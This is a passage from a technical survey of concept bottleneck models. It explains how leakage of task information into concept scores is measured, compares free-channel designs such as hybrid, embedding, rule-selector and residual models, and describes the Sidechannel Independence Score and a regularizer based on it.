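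They tested the measure on synthetic data with a built-in leak. The first b of each example's d features determine its true concepts, with some randomness. The remaining features form a leakage term, which is added to the concept scores and used with the true concepts to generate the label. Raising b leaves fewer features to leak, so the estimate should fall. They tried 30 values of b in each configuration, with 500 to 10,000 examples, 500 or 2,500 features, 50 or 200 concepts, and two noise levels.

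The estimates fell as b rose in nearly all configurations, but they depended heavily on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, followed the expected trend most reliably. A network with one hidden layer did reasonably well when noise was low. A random forest often produced negative estimates, and in the noisier and smaller settings its estimates barely changed with the amount of leakage.

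The experiment supports using the measure to rank leaks within a controlled setting. It does not show that an estimate of 0.4 bits, for example, is correct, because Makonnen and colleagues checked the direction of the trend but not how close the estimates were to a known true value. They also constructed the "predicted" concepts by formula. In a preliminary test with actual joint models, still on synthetic data, estimated leakage fell as λ rose, which fits the previous section's account of joint training.

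### Locating the leak in a decision tree

A single number for a whole model does not show which predictions use the leaked information. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) starts from the same quantity, the information that soft concepts add about the label once the hard concepts are known, and breaks it down by case.

One method first trains a decision tree to predict the task label from the true yes/no concepts. Each example follows a path of questions to a leaf, such as "long, not thick, wide", and the tree stops splitting when a further question would not help or would leave too few examples in a leaf. For each leaf, the method then replaces the concepts on its path with the concept predictor's probabilities, keeps the other concepts as yes/no values, and tries to grow a new tree from that point with the same minimum leaf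 size. If the new tree can split a group that the yes/no tree could not, the probabilities must contain information that the yes/no values lack.

The size of the leak is the information gain of the new split, which is the label's entropy in the leaf minus the average entropy of the two subgroups, weighted by size. Suppose a leaf holds 50 images of sixes and 50 of eights, so the label's entropy is one bit. If a threshold on the "large length" score splits them into two groups of 50, each with 40 of one digit and 10 of the other, the average entropy falls to 0.72 bits and the gain is 0.28 bits.

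Ragkousis and Parbhoo applied this to images of the digits 6, 8 and 9, using length, thickness and width as concepts. The yes/no tree had 15 paths. They extended it once with scores from a concept predictor trained only on concepts, and once with scores from a jointly trained model. These are the seven paths that at least one version could extend:

| Path | Accuracy, yes/no concepts | Accuracy, separately trained scores (gain in bits) | Accuracy, jointly trained scores (gain in bits) |
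|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.8% | 45.8% (0.054 and 0.006) | 60.5% (0.191 and 0.191) |
| 7 | 37.4% | 41.7% (0.111) | no split |
| 9 | 52.6% | no split | 90.7% (0.795) |
| 10 | 58.3% | no split | 91.5% (0.715) |
| 13 | 39.2% | no split | 82.0% (0.931) |
| 14 | 44.9% | 57.7% (0.230) | 80.7% (0.968) |
| 15 | 55.1% | no split | 84.2% (0.911) |

Separately trained scores leaked a little on three paths, while jointly trained scores leaked heavily on five and moderately on a sixth. Better recognition of length or width does not easily explain the difference, because the true values of those concepts could not separate these digits. This difference is some of the clearest evidence that joint training puts task information into concept scores. The smallest gains are less certain, because a tree searches many thresholds and can find a slightly useful split by luck.

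On the bird data, Ragkousis and Parbhoo kept 45 of the 112 concepts, and one path of the tree did not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The probability of a solid breast pattern separated them, with red-bellied woodpeckers scoring below 70%. This split relies on leakage, because the yes/no concept does not contain the distinction, but a user could still make sense of it. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo added more concepts, the total gain from such splits shrank, as one would expect if leakage fills gaps in the concept set.

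Ragkousis and Parbhoo's method also limits leakage by allowing probabilities only at the ends of paths. On the bird data, this raised accuracy only from 46.5% to 47.4%, while a tree that could use probabilities everywhere reached 55.6%. Concept accuracy was 94.8% in all three cases. They trained the joint model with a linear task predictor and fitted the trees afterwards. For joint models, the trees therefore show what information the scores make available, but the original task predictor may have used it differently.

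### Purity tests

A simpler test, which needs no estimate of entropy, is to train a small helper model to predict one concept from the score for a different concept and record the AUC. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023), by Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, introduces two measures based on this idea.

The oracle impurity score compares two tables of AUCs. The first measures how well each learned concept predicts each true concept, and the second measures how well each concept's true labels predict the other concepts. Large differences mean that the learned concepts contain more, or less, information about other concepts than the true labels do.

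Testing one score at a time can miss information that is spread over several. Suppose one score encodes a coin toss, and another encodes whether the toss matches the concept "black tail". Neither score alone gives any information about the tail, but together they determine whether it is black. The niche impurity score covers such cases by setting aside, for each concept, the learned concepts most closely related to it (its "niche") and testing how well all the remaining ones together predict it. The resulting AUC is averaged over concepts and over all thresholds for niche membership. A value of about 0.5 means the remaining scores contain nothing useful for predicting the concepts, and values near 1 mean that information about the concepts is widely dispersed.

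Both measures compare scores with concept labels, so they cannot detect a concept predictor that gets the right answer from the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) demonstrates this on a dataset of two-object images. Altering parts of the input that should not matter for a concept changed some models' predictions of that concept, yet neither purity measure showed impurity in any model. Purity tests also cover only named concepts. In the majority example, a score that encodes the unnamed third attribute would pass both, because that attribute is independent of the other two.

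### Correlated concepts and large representations

Concepts are often correlated, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) recommends the two purity measures partly because they do not assume that concepts are independent. Suppose half of all birds have black wings, half have black tails, and the two labels agree in 80% of birds. The true tail label then predicts wing colour with an AUC of 0.80. Someone who expected a clean score to give 0.5 would wrongly infer a leak, so the comparison with true labels is necessary.

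A model can leak even when it predicts every concept as well as the images allow. Suppose the photographs never show the tail. The best estimate of the probability that the tail is black is then 80% for a bird with black wings and 20% for any other bird. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities can't predict the tail any better, but its tail score reveals wing colour perfectly. The AUC for predicting wing colour from the tail score is 1, and the score carries 1 bit of information about the wings, while the true tail label carries 0.28. Rounding the score doesn't remove the leakage, because the rounded score still matches the wing colour. The 0.72-bit difference is inter-concept leakage by definition, but neither the task loss nor a poor training method caused it. A positive leakage score is therefore hard to interpret alone, and comparing models trained in different ways on the same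 data is more informative.

Leakage is also hard to measure in representations with many dimensions. Concept Embedding Models, for example, represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. In an earlier version of their study of leakage scores, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) concluded that these models leak substantially whatever their settings. The published version describes leakage about the task as part of the models' design and also reports leakage between concepts. The exact size of the leaks is uncertain because the number of dimensions biases the estimates. With many dimensions, even an example's nearest neighbours are far away, so a method that relies on close neighbours needs far more data.

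In a finite collection of photographs, almost every image has a slightly different soft score, so a lookup table could recover every label from the later decimal places. No useful measure should count that as leakage. In practice, each measure counts the information that a particular tool, such as a nearest-neighbour method, XGBoost or a small network, can extract and apply to new examples. A stronger tool will find more information, some of which a linear task predictor may be unable to use.

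### Clean scores and an unused concept

*Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) looks at the model's decision. Its measure, Irrelevant Concept Contribution, is how much concepts that are irrelevant to a class contribute to that class's prediction. The paper reports state-of-the-art accuracy on common datasets using only relevant concepts that count in favour of the predicted class. This approach addresses models that, for example, use "wheel" to recognise a cat. It may miss extra information encoded in a relevant concept's score, so it complements the other measures but cannot replace them.

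Most leakage measures don't include the model's decision, which matters when the model has a free channel. In the earlier example of a majority model with two correct hard scores and a free channel that encodes the label, task leakage, inter-concept leakage and I(Y;Ĉ|C) are all zero, and each score predicts the other concept with an AUC of 0.5.

This model could have either of two task predictors. One copies the free channel and ignores both attributes. The other uses the attributes when they agree and the channel only when they disagree. Both are always right, and every measure gives them the same result. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes treating the channel as one more concept representation, which raises I(Y;Ĉ|C) to 0.5 bits for both predictors. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that using the task predictor's output in place of the scores might capture leakage better, but this also gives 0.5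 bits for both because their outputs are identical. Their outputs differ only when someone changes the concepts. Flipping both attributes never changes the first predictor's answer but reverses the second's in half of all cases.

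## The free channel: its designs and why training does not fix what it carries

A majority model that uses only its two named attributes cannot get more than 75% of labels right, however well it detects them. A free channel removes that limit by giving the task predictor another source of information about the input. Developers also hope that it will keep information about the third attribute out of the two named scores. Without the channel, joint training pushes that information into the scores because they are the task predictor's only source of information, and adding another source should remove that pressure.

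The basic design works only if the free channel carries information that the named concepts lack. It does not ensure this, because no one labels the channel's contents.

### One formula, five designs

Debot and Marra show that models with a free channel share one structure. A concept predictor computes the concepts c from the input x, a second network computes the channel's content z from x, and the task predictor combines the two to predict the label y:

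p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z)

The sum runs over every combination of c and z, weighting the probability each combination gives to the label by how likely that combination is. For example, a majority model might give the first attribute a 90% chance of being present and the second a 20% chance, while its channel gives the third an 80% chance. The label is yes in four of the eight combinations, with probabilities of 14.4% (all three present), 57.6% (first and third only), 3.6% (first and second only) and 1.6% (second and third only). The model therefore gives "yes" a probability of 77.2%.

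Many models skip this averaging and pass on one value for each concept and one for the channel, so the sum has a single term and the task predictor runs once. In either case, z depends on the input and not on c, so the channel does not change when a user corrects a concept.

| Design | What the free channel carries | How the task predictor uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model | Values of extra, unlabelled nodes in the bottleneck | A neural network takes named and unlabelled nodes together |
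| Additional unsupervised concepts | Unlabelled concepts, plus a weight for every concept that changes with the input | Multiplies each concept by its weight and adds up the results |
| Post-hoc model with a residual | A score for each class, computed from the original network's embedding | Adds this score to the one from the named concepts |
| Concept embedding model | Two vectors per named concept, one for "present" and one for "absent" | Mixes the two vectors according to the concept's score and feeds the mixtures to a neural network |
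| Rule selector | A choice of logic rule for this input | Applies the rule to the named concepts |

The simplest design is the hybrid model, which *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes as a bottleneck with k named concepts and m extra dimensions that have no concept labels. The other designs restrict the form of the channel or of the task predictor so that a person can follow more of the calculation.

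*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) starts from the idea that people rely on know-how they can't put into words, and uses unlabelled concepts to represent it. On the bird dataset, adding 144 unlabelled concepts to the 112 named ones reduced task error from 19.9% to 17.7% and slightly reduced concept error. Adding only 16 reduced task error to 18.3%.

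Two of Sawada and Nakamura's comparisons suggest that the named concepts contributed little to this accuracy. A model with 256 unlabelled concepts and no named ones had an error of 19.1%, lower than the ordinary bottleneck's. When they replaced named concepts with unlabelled ones, keeping the total at 112, task error barely changed. They didn't report what happens when a user corrects a concept.

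Sawada and Nakamura also looked at what the unlabelled concepts had learned in a second dataset, where the model chooses a driving action from a video frame. Saliency maps for one of these concepts highlighted traffic signs, signals and the cars ahead together. The researchers call such a concept an entangled set of things that people would name separately.

The free channel in this design includes the task predictor's weights as well as the unlabelled concepts. An ordinary linear task predictor has fixed weights, but here a network computes a new weight for every concept, including the named ones, from each image. If "red light" has a score of 1, its contribution to "stop" is whatever weight the network gives it for that image. The weights could carry the answer even if the model had no unlabelled concepts. A penalty during training makes the weights insensitive to small changes in the concepts,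 which limits this freedom but doesn't remove it.

### Two solutions with the same loss

In a hybrid model of the majority task with two named nodes and one unlabelled node, the unlabelled node can carry the third attribute, in which case the task predictor counts how many of the three are present. The unlabelled node can instead carry the label itself, and the task predictor can then copy the label and ignore the named attributes.

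Both solutions are right every time. They have the same concept loss because their named scores are identical. The joint training loss is therefore the same for both, whatever the concept weight λ. More training data of the same kind won't separate them either, since they agree on every input.

The two models behave differently when someone changes a concept. Suppose an input has the first and third attributes, so the correct answer is yes, but the concept predictor misses the first. The model whose channel carries the third attribute counts one attribute and predicts no. Once a user corrects the mistake, it counts two and predicts yes. The model whose channel carries the label predicts yes both before and after the correction. If its channel were wrong, it would predict no both times, and no correction to the named concepts could help.

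Suppose each named score is wrong for 10% of inputs, the channel is also wrong for 10%, and these errors are independent. The test accuracies are then as follows.

| What the channel carries | No correction | First attribute corrected | Both named attributes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third attribute | 86.4% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| The label | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The model that copies the label is more accurate until someone corrects a concept, so a developer who chose between the two models on ordinary test accuracy would pick the one that corrections cannot improve.

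The channel could instead carry whether the label *matches* the first attribute, which together with that attribute also determines the answer. With the same error rates, correcting the first attribute would raise accuracy from 82% to 90%, which looks healthy. But the model would still be using the attribute incorrectly, because flipping it would always flip the answer, whereas under the majority rule it should do so only when the other two attributes disagree.

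### What an unlabelled node learned in practice

Mahinpei and colleagues trained networks on a version of the majority task to see which solution they would find. Each example has three coordinates, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. An attribute is present if its coordinate is positive. The network does not receive the coordinates directly. Its seven inputs are w + sin(w) and w + cos(w) for each coordinate w, plus the sum of the three squares. (The paper calls these functions non-invertible, but w + sin(w) always increases with w, so the inputs do determine the label.)

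Mahinpei and colleagues used 2,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and compared three jointly trained models. M1 has three bottleneck nodes, one for each attribute, all trained on concept labels. M2 has only the nodes for the first two attributes. M3 has those two nodes plus an unlabelled one, which makes it a hybrid model. The results below use λ = 0.1, which they found gave the best balance between concept accuracy and task accuracy.

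M2 reached an AUC of 0.999, although a network given the true values of M2's two concepts reached only 0.875, the ceiling calculated earlier. M2 had no free channel, so the extra information must have come through the named scores. Its AUC stayed above 0.98 and its accuracy above 90% at every λ up to 0.1. Accuracy dropped significantly only at larger values of λ, which hold the scores closer to their concepts.

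Mahinpei and colleagues then measured how well each node's output ranks examples by each attribute. Because the attributes are independent, a clean node should score 1 for its own attribute and 0.5 for the others.

| Node | AUC, first attribute | AUC, second attribute | AUC, third attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, first | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| M1, second | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| M1, third | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
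| M2, first | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| M2, second | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| M3, first | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| M3, second | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| M3, unlabelled | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that adding an unlabelled node does not prevent leakage, and M3's named nodes did still predict the third attribute, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. But the node reduced the leakage, because without it those AUCs were about 0.75. With it, the named nodes leaked only slightly more about the third attribute than the nodes of M1, which had a complete concept set, and they matched their own concepts better than M2's nodes did. So the channel relieved much of the pressure on the named scores to carry other information, as its designers intended.

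The unlabelled node is harder to interpret. Mahinpei and colleagues say that it did not consistently align with the missing attribute, since its AUC for that attribute was 0.4 ± 0.4. However, nothing fixes the direction of an unlabelled node, and an AUC of 0 is as informative as an AUC of 1 because reversing the ranking makes it perfect. An average near 0.5 can therefore include runs in which the node was informative. If the ± values are standard deviations across runs, a spread of 0.4 means that some runs must have been close to 0 or 1. In those runs the node carried the missing attribute quite well, sometimes with the ranking reversed.

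The spreads also hint at which solution the networks found. A node that carried only the third attribute would have an AUC of 0.5 for each named attribute in every run, and 0 or 1 for the third. With the direction varying at random, the spreads would be 0, 0 and 0.5. A node that carried the label would have an AUC of 0.25 or 0.75 for all three attributes, since the label agrees with each of them three-quarters of the time, and all three spreads would be 0.25. The reported spreads of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 fall between these patterns. The solution may have differed between runs, or the node may have carried a blend in each run. Either way, the node held information about attributes that already had their own nodes.

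Leakage also distorted how important the concepts appeared. The three attributes count equally towards the label, but Mahinpei and colleagues report that the learned task predictor made the first one look more important than it is.

### A channel that does nearly all the work

With only three attributes, copying the label simplifies the network's computation only a little. Real tasks have many more concepts, and the channel can replace them much more completely. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) trained the task predictor on true concept labels and stopped the task loss from changing the concept predictor. This blocks the usual leakage through the named scores, so any remaining problem comes from the channel.

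On the bird data, their basic free-channel model classified 79% of photographs correctly, four percentage points more than the bottleneck without a channel. Accuracy fell only to 75% when they replaced each photograph's concept scores with those of another photograph chosen at random, but it fell to 4% when they put random values in the channel. The model depended almost entirely on the channel, even though the bottleneck could identify 99% of the birds when given the true concepts.

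One of their results seems to contradict this: giving the free-channel model the true concepts raised its accuracy to 93%, which could not happen if it ignored them. The task predictor's form may explain both findings. For the birds, it was a single layer, which adds up evidence from the concepts and the channel for each species. If the channel's evidence is much stronger, the concepts change the prediction only when the channel gives a few species nearly equal scores. The true concepts then raise the correct species above the others, while concepts from a random bird mostly add to species whose scores from the channel are already too low.

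The channel did the most harm on the knee X-rays. It raised accuracy there from 69% to 72%, but when Zabounidis and colleagues supplied the true concepts, the bottleneck without a channel reached 96% and the model with one reached only 78%. A radiologist who planned to correct the model's concepts would therefore have been much better off without the channel.

### Tying the channel to the named concepts

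The unlabelled nodes in a hybrid model have no connection to any particular concept. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) identifies this as the reason why hybrid models recover accuracy at the expense of interpretability and of their response to interventions. The paper's alternative attaches the extra capacity to the concepts themselves. For each named concept, the network computes two vectors from the input, one to represent the concept as present and one to represent it as absent. It predicts the concept's score ĉ from these vectors, then passes on the mixture

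ĉ · (present vector) + (1 − ĉ) · (absent vector)

A user who corrects the concept to "yes" sets ĉ to 1, so the task predictor receives only the "present" vector. The correction affects the prediction if the two vectors differ in ways that matter for the task.

But both vectors come from the input and can hold more than the concept. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), which builds on this design, describes it as a way to give the task predictor information about concepts that have no training labels. The vectors can also hold the task label, y. Suppose one coordinate is y in both vectors, while the other coordinates differ according to the concept. If the concept's score is ĉ, the mixture's value for that coordinate is ĉ·y + (1 − ĉ)·y, which is y for any ĉ. A task predictor that uses only this coordinate will give the same answer however a user sets the concept.

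*Concept Embedding Models* adds a training step called RandInt, which replaces randomly chosen concept scores with their true values. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that this made interventions at test time more effective. It helps because a task predictor that uses the true concept gets a lower loss whenever the rest of the vectors leave the answer uncertain. But if the vectors already contain the label, replacing concept scores changes neither the prediction nor the loss, so RandInt doesn't stop the channel from carrying everything.

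Rule selectors restrict the channel more tightly, because it carries only a choice of logic rule. The Concept Memory Reasoner learns a fixed set of rules and uses the channel to pick one for each input. The related Deep Concept Reasoner composes a new rule for each input by selecting the relevant concepts and specifying whether each should be true or false. In both, a person can read the rule and check that it gives the answer.

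The majority task has a solution of this kind. If the third attribute is present, the label is yes when either named attribute is present. If the third attribute is absent, the label is yes when both named attributes are present. A model with these two rules needs its channel to carry only the third attribute. But a model with the rules "always yes" and "always no" is just as accurate, and its channel carries the label itself, since the choice of rule determines the answer.

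Debot and Marra give a subtler case, in which five concepts are all true and the channel selects the rule "yes if all five are true". The user sees a rule that mentions every concept and gives the right answer. A rule requiring only the first concept, or none of them, would have given the same answer. The explanation leaves out why the model chose this rule, a choice made only by the network behind the channel.

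### Complete concepts that still need a channel

All these designs are meant to make up for missing concepts, but a channel can also be necessary when no concepts are missing, if the task predictor is too simple. Debot and Marra give the example of an exclusive-or, where the label is yes if exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the label, so the concept set is complete and I(Y;X|C), the measure of incompleteness, is zero.

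A linear task predictor cannot compute a label that is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present and no otherwise. Such a predictor multiplies the concepts by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a constant b, and outputs yes if the total is positive. For it to output yes when only one concept is present, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive. For it to output no when neither is present, b must not be positive. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b. Since −b is at least zero, w₁ + w₂ + b is positive, and the predictor outputs yes when both concepts are present, where the label is no. If the four cases are equally common, its accuracy can't exceed 75%.

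A free channel removes this problem. One unlabelled node can carry "first but not second" and another "second but not first", and the linear layer then only needs to add them. Accuracy rises to 100%, although the channel adds no new information about the label. But the weights on the concepts themselves can now be zero, in which case correcting a concept does not change the prediction.

A better solution with a single node has the node carry 1 if both concepts are present and 0 otherwise. The task predictor then computes the first concept plus the second minus twice the node. The result is 1 when exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise, and it uses both concepts. The training loss is again the same for a channel that bypasses the concepts and one that complements them.

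Debot and Marra conclude that on complicated tasks, a readable task predictor makes a model rely more on inputs that people can't understand. A linear layer lets people see how each input contributes to the answer, but it has to use the channel more heavily than a neural network would. A penalty on overlap between the channel and the concepts could do damage here, because everything useful in the channel is a combination of named concepts.

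Debot and Marra observed this on a task where the model sees two handwritten digits and has to predict their sum. The concepts record which digit is in each image, so they're enough to determine the sum. Models with linear task predictors were accurate only if they relied on the channel. Models with neural networks as task predictors also relied on it when trained for accuracy alone, even though they could have computed the sum from the concepts.

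A more expressive task predictor that people can still read can solve the exclusive-or case without a channel. When Debot and Marra gave the Concept Memory Reasoner rules from a decision tree fitted to the true concepts and labels, it reached nearly perfect accuracy on the digit task with almost no dependence on the channel. Before adding a channel to fix poor accuracy, a developer could therefore train a flexible model on the true concepts and, if it does well, rule out the concept set as the problem.

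### Fitting the channel last

If joint training lets the channel take over, one might train the concept part first and add the channel afterwards, as Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) do for the hybrid version in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They start with an existing network, which they leave unchanged. For each concept, they collect images with and without it, train a linear classifier to separate their embeddings, and use the direction it finds as the concept's direction. An image's concept score is its embedding's position along that direction. They then train a sparse linear task predictor, with many weights at or near zero, to predict the label from these scores.

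They then froze all of this and fit a second linear predictor, the residual, which takes the network's full embedding and adds its output to the concept part's output. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 52.0% with concepts alone to 68.0% with the residual, close to the original network's 70.1%. On the bird dataset, it rose from 58.8% to 61.0%, compared with 61.2% for the original network.

Training the concept part before the channel has two advantages. The concept part learns to predict the label as well as it can before any channel exists, so it can't come to rely on the channel for predictions the concepts could support. A user can also drop the residual at any time and recover the concept-only model. However, this training order doesn't determine how much the combined model depends on its concepts.

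The algebra shows why. Write f for the embedding, C for the matrix of concept directions, W for the concept weights and R for the residual's weights. Leaving out constants, the combined score is

W·C·f + R·f = (W·C + R)·f

If a linear classifier on the embedding has weights V, the residual lets the model reproduce it exactly by setting R = V − W·C. This works for any concept weights and directions, including the meaningless random projections that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested. Recovering accuracy is therefore nearly automatic and is no evidence about the concepts. Only a small penalty on the size of R and the limited length of training work against the residual taking over the prediction completely.

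The frozen concept part does not steer the residual towards the missing attribute either. Suppose that in the majority task it gives a score of +4 if both named attributes are present, −4 if both are absent and 0 if they disagree, and that a positive total means yes. A residual that carries the third attribute adds or subtracts some amount t, which must stay below 4, or the residual would overrule two named attributes that agree. A residual that carries the label has no such limit. It always pushes towards the right answer, so the training loss keeps falling as the residual grows, and once it exceeds 4 the concepts can no longer change any answer. Even if both residuals have a size of 2, the one that carries the label has the lower average loss, 0.06 against 0.10.

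Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked whether the residual overrides the concept part. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it mostly changed predictions in which the concept part had low confidence and was probably wrong. They take this as a sign that the residual changes predictions only when necessary. But a residual that carried the whole label would produce much the same pattern, because its predictions would match the concept part's wherever those are right. They acknowledge that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, and suggest that future work should limit it explicitly.

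Yuksekgonul and colleagues' editing experiments test dependence more directly. In one of ten scenarios, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but the test photographs of tables did not. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Across the scenarios, such edits raised accuracy on average by 9.3 points without the residual and by 5.8 points with it. They attribute the smaller gain to information about the misleading concept in the residual, which the edit does not change.

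That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. The model without a residual gained more in six of the ten scenarios, less in three and the same in one. In a separate study, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove in nine scenarios, and the average gains were nearly equal, at 9.9 points without the residual and 9.4 with it. That study used a different set of concepts, derived from CLIP, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

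The residual seems to do little to help or hinder the correction of individual predictions. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested a residual on datasets where simple post-hoc models had responded poorly to interventions. Average performance improved slightly, but accuracy rose no more steeply as users corrected more concepts. The formula predicts this, because correcting a concept changes the total score by the concept's weight times the size of the correction, and neither the frozen weight nor the correction depends on the residual.

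Debot and Marra tested a related arrangement on the CelebA faces. They trained the concept part to predict the label by itself and had the channel add to its output. Disabling the channel changed this model's predictions only slightly less often than it changed those of a model trained in the usual way.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another option, incremental residual models, which first learn residual directions that capture the missing information and then try to match them with additional concepts that people can understand. A direction with a good match can join the concept list, where a user can inspect and correct it. The match needs the same scrutiny as any other concept score, because a direction that mostly tracks the label may still resemble a plausible concept.

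## Measuring how far predictions depend on the free channel

A tester can check whether a model needs its free channel by removing the channel and checking which predictions change. The task predictor still needs a value for the channel, so the tester has to supply one that carries no information about the input. Debot and Marra's measure is based on this idea and distinguishes models that leakage measures cannot.

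### The Sidechannel Independence Score

In normal use, the model computes both the concepts c and the channel's content z from the input x. In the test, it still predicts the concepts from the input, but p(z|x) gives way to p(z), the distribution of the channel's values over the whole dataset:

p(ȳ|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z) · p(y|c,z)

Debot and Marra call normal use "default mode" and the altered run "bottleneck mode", because in the altered run the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same most likely label, so computing it does not require the true labels. A score of 1 means that losing the channel's information never changes the most likely label.

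In a majority model whose two named scores are always correct and whose channel carries the third attribute, bottleneck mode turns the third attribute into a coin toss. The toss makes no difference when the named attributes agree, as they do for half of the inputs. When they disagree, bottleneck mode gives yes and no equal probability, so it matches the normal answer half the time, however it breaks the tie. The score is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75. If the channel instead carries the label and the task predictor copies it, bottleneck mode gives yes and no equal probability for every input, and the score is 0.5.

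These two models have the same accuracy and training loss, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.5 is useful. But the second model's 0.5 is entirely coincidental, since none of its answers depends on a concept. Debot and Marra treat a prediction as representation interpretable when the two modes coincide, so half of this model's predictions would qualify.

The credit grows when one label is common. If 90% of labels were "yes", a model that copied the label from its channel would always answer "yes" in bottleneck mode and would score 0.9. A score therefore means little without the frequency of the most common label. Debot and Marra use a stricter version on their digit task, where almost every possible sum is wrong for a given pair of images. This version counts a match only if all the labels match. They use the plain version on CelebA.

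The score is also an estimate from a sample. Debot and Marra give an example with 1,000 cases and a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, which is too narrow. The bound they cite gives a margin of about 4.3 points on either side, and even the usual approximation for a proportion near 60% gives 3 points. A margin of 2 points would require about 4,600 cases with the bound or 2,300 with the approximation. Sampling error of this size hardly matters when telling 0.75 from 0.5, but it matters when ranking two training methods whose scores are a few points apart.

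### Readable inputs and a readable task predictor

Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability. Representation interpretability concerns the information a prediction is based on. Functional interpretability concerns whether a person can follow how the task predictor turns its inputs into an answer. A linear layer or a logic rule is functionally interpretable, but a neural network is not.

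A model can have understandable inputs without an understandable calculation, or the reverse. When a neural network predicts the label from clean named concepts alone, people can understand its inputs but not how it combines them. People can fully follow the calculation of a linear layer whose only nonzero weight is on an unlabelled neuron, but they learn only that the answer depends on that neuron.

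Debot and Marra compared five models that differ in this respect.

| Model | Task predictor | Functionally interpretable? | What it can compute from concepts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model | Neural network | No | Any function |
| Concept embedding model | Neural network | No | Any function |
| Linear hybrid model | Linear layer | Yes | Linear functions |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | A rule composed for each input | Yes | Linear functions |
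| Concept Memory Reasoner | A rule chosen from a learned set | Yes | More as the number of rules grows |

Debot and Marra used "Male", "Young" and "Attractive" as the task labels on CelebA. They removed these from the concept list, and the remaining attributes do not determine them. On MNIST-Addition, the concepts determine the sum of the digits. They rounded concept predictions to yes or no and kept the task loss from changing the concept predictor, so leakage through the named scores should have had little effect on the comparison.

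Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both datasets. On the digit task, even those with neural task predictors, which did not need the channel, had low scores.

### Adding the score to the training loss

To make training favour the concepts, Debot and Marra add a penalty they call SIS regularization. Training maximises

log p(y|c,x) + α · log p(c|x) − β · DIV

where DIV measures how far the label probabilities in default mode are from those in bottleneck mode, and the developer chooses the weights α and β. The score itself is a count of matches, which changes in jumps and provides no gradient, so the penalty compares probabilities instead. One option for DIV is total variation distance, which for a yes/no label is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes".

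In the majority example, even with a small β, the penalty breaks the tie in favor of the solution where the channel carries the third attribute. In that solution, the two modes differ by 0.5 when the named attributes disagree and by 0 otherwise, which averages 0.25 over all inputs. If the task predictor instead copies the label from the channel, the two modes differ by 0.5 on every input.

A larger β can reduce the penalty by making the model less confident, without changing which answers the channel decides. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the correct label on inputs whose named attributes disagree. Bottleneck mode gives 1/2, so the loss on these inputs is −ln q + β(q − 1/2). The best q is 1 if β is at most 1, 1/β if β is between 1 and 2, and 1/2 if β is larger. At β = 1.5, the model gives the correct label a probability of 67%. It is still right every time, but it still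 needs the channel to be right, and its score is still 0.75. The model stops using the channel only when β reaches 2, and then accuracy drops to 75% and the score rises to 1. On real data the change should be more gradual, because the concepts determine the label more firmly for some inputs than for others.

Debot and Marra tried penalty weights from 0.0001 to 5. On CelebA, models with higher scores were somewhat less accurate. On the digit task, models with neural task predictors stopped using the channel and stayed accurate. No intermediate setting worked well for models limited to linear functions, which need the channel to be accurate on this task. The plots show only the best trade-offs from a grid search, so a developer who tries one setting may do worse.

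The effect on a readable task predictor is easiest to see in the linear hybrid model. Its most accurate version on CelebA classified 84.94% correctly without the penalty and 84.75% with it, so accuracy alone would give a developer no reason to choose the penalised model. For the label "Young", however, many of the largest weights in the unpenalised model belonged to unlabelled neurons, from which a reader cannot learn why a face counts as young. In the penalised model, the large weights belonged to concepts such as "Gray Hair", and most of the total weight had moved from the free channel to the concepts.

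Correcting concepts also raised accuracy more when the models were trained with the penalty, as one would expect if their task predictors had learned to rely on the concepts. Debot and Marra tested this by taking the most accurate unpenalised version of each model, retraining it with various penalty weights, and correcting concepts in a random order.

They also compared the penalty with dropout, which *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses to switch off the whole channel at random during training. On the CelebA hybrid model, dropout raised the score less than the penalty did, and could not raise it further without hurting accuracy. The comparison somewhat favors the penalty, which trains the model on a quantity closely related to the score.

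### What to put in the channel's place

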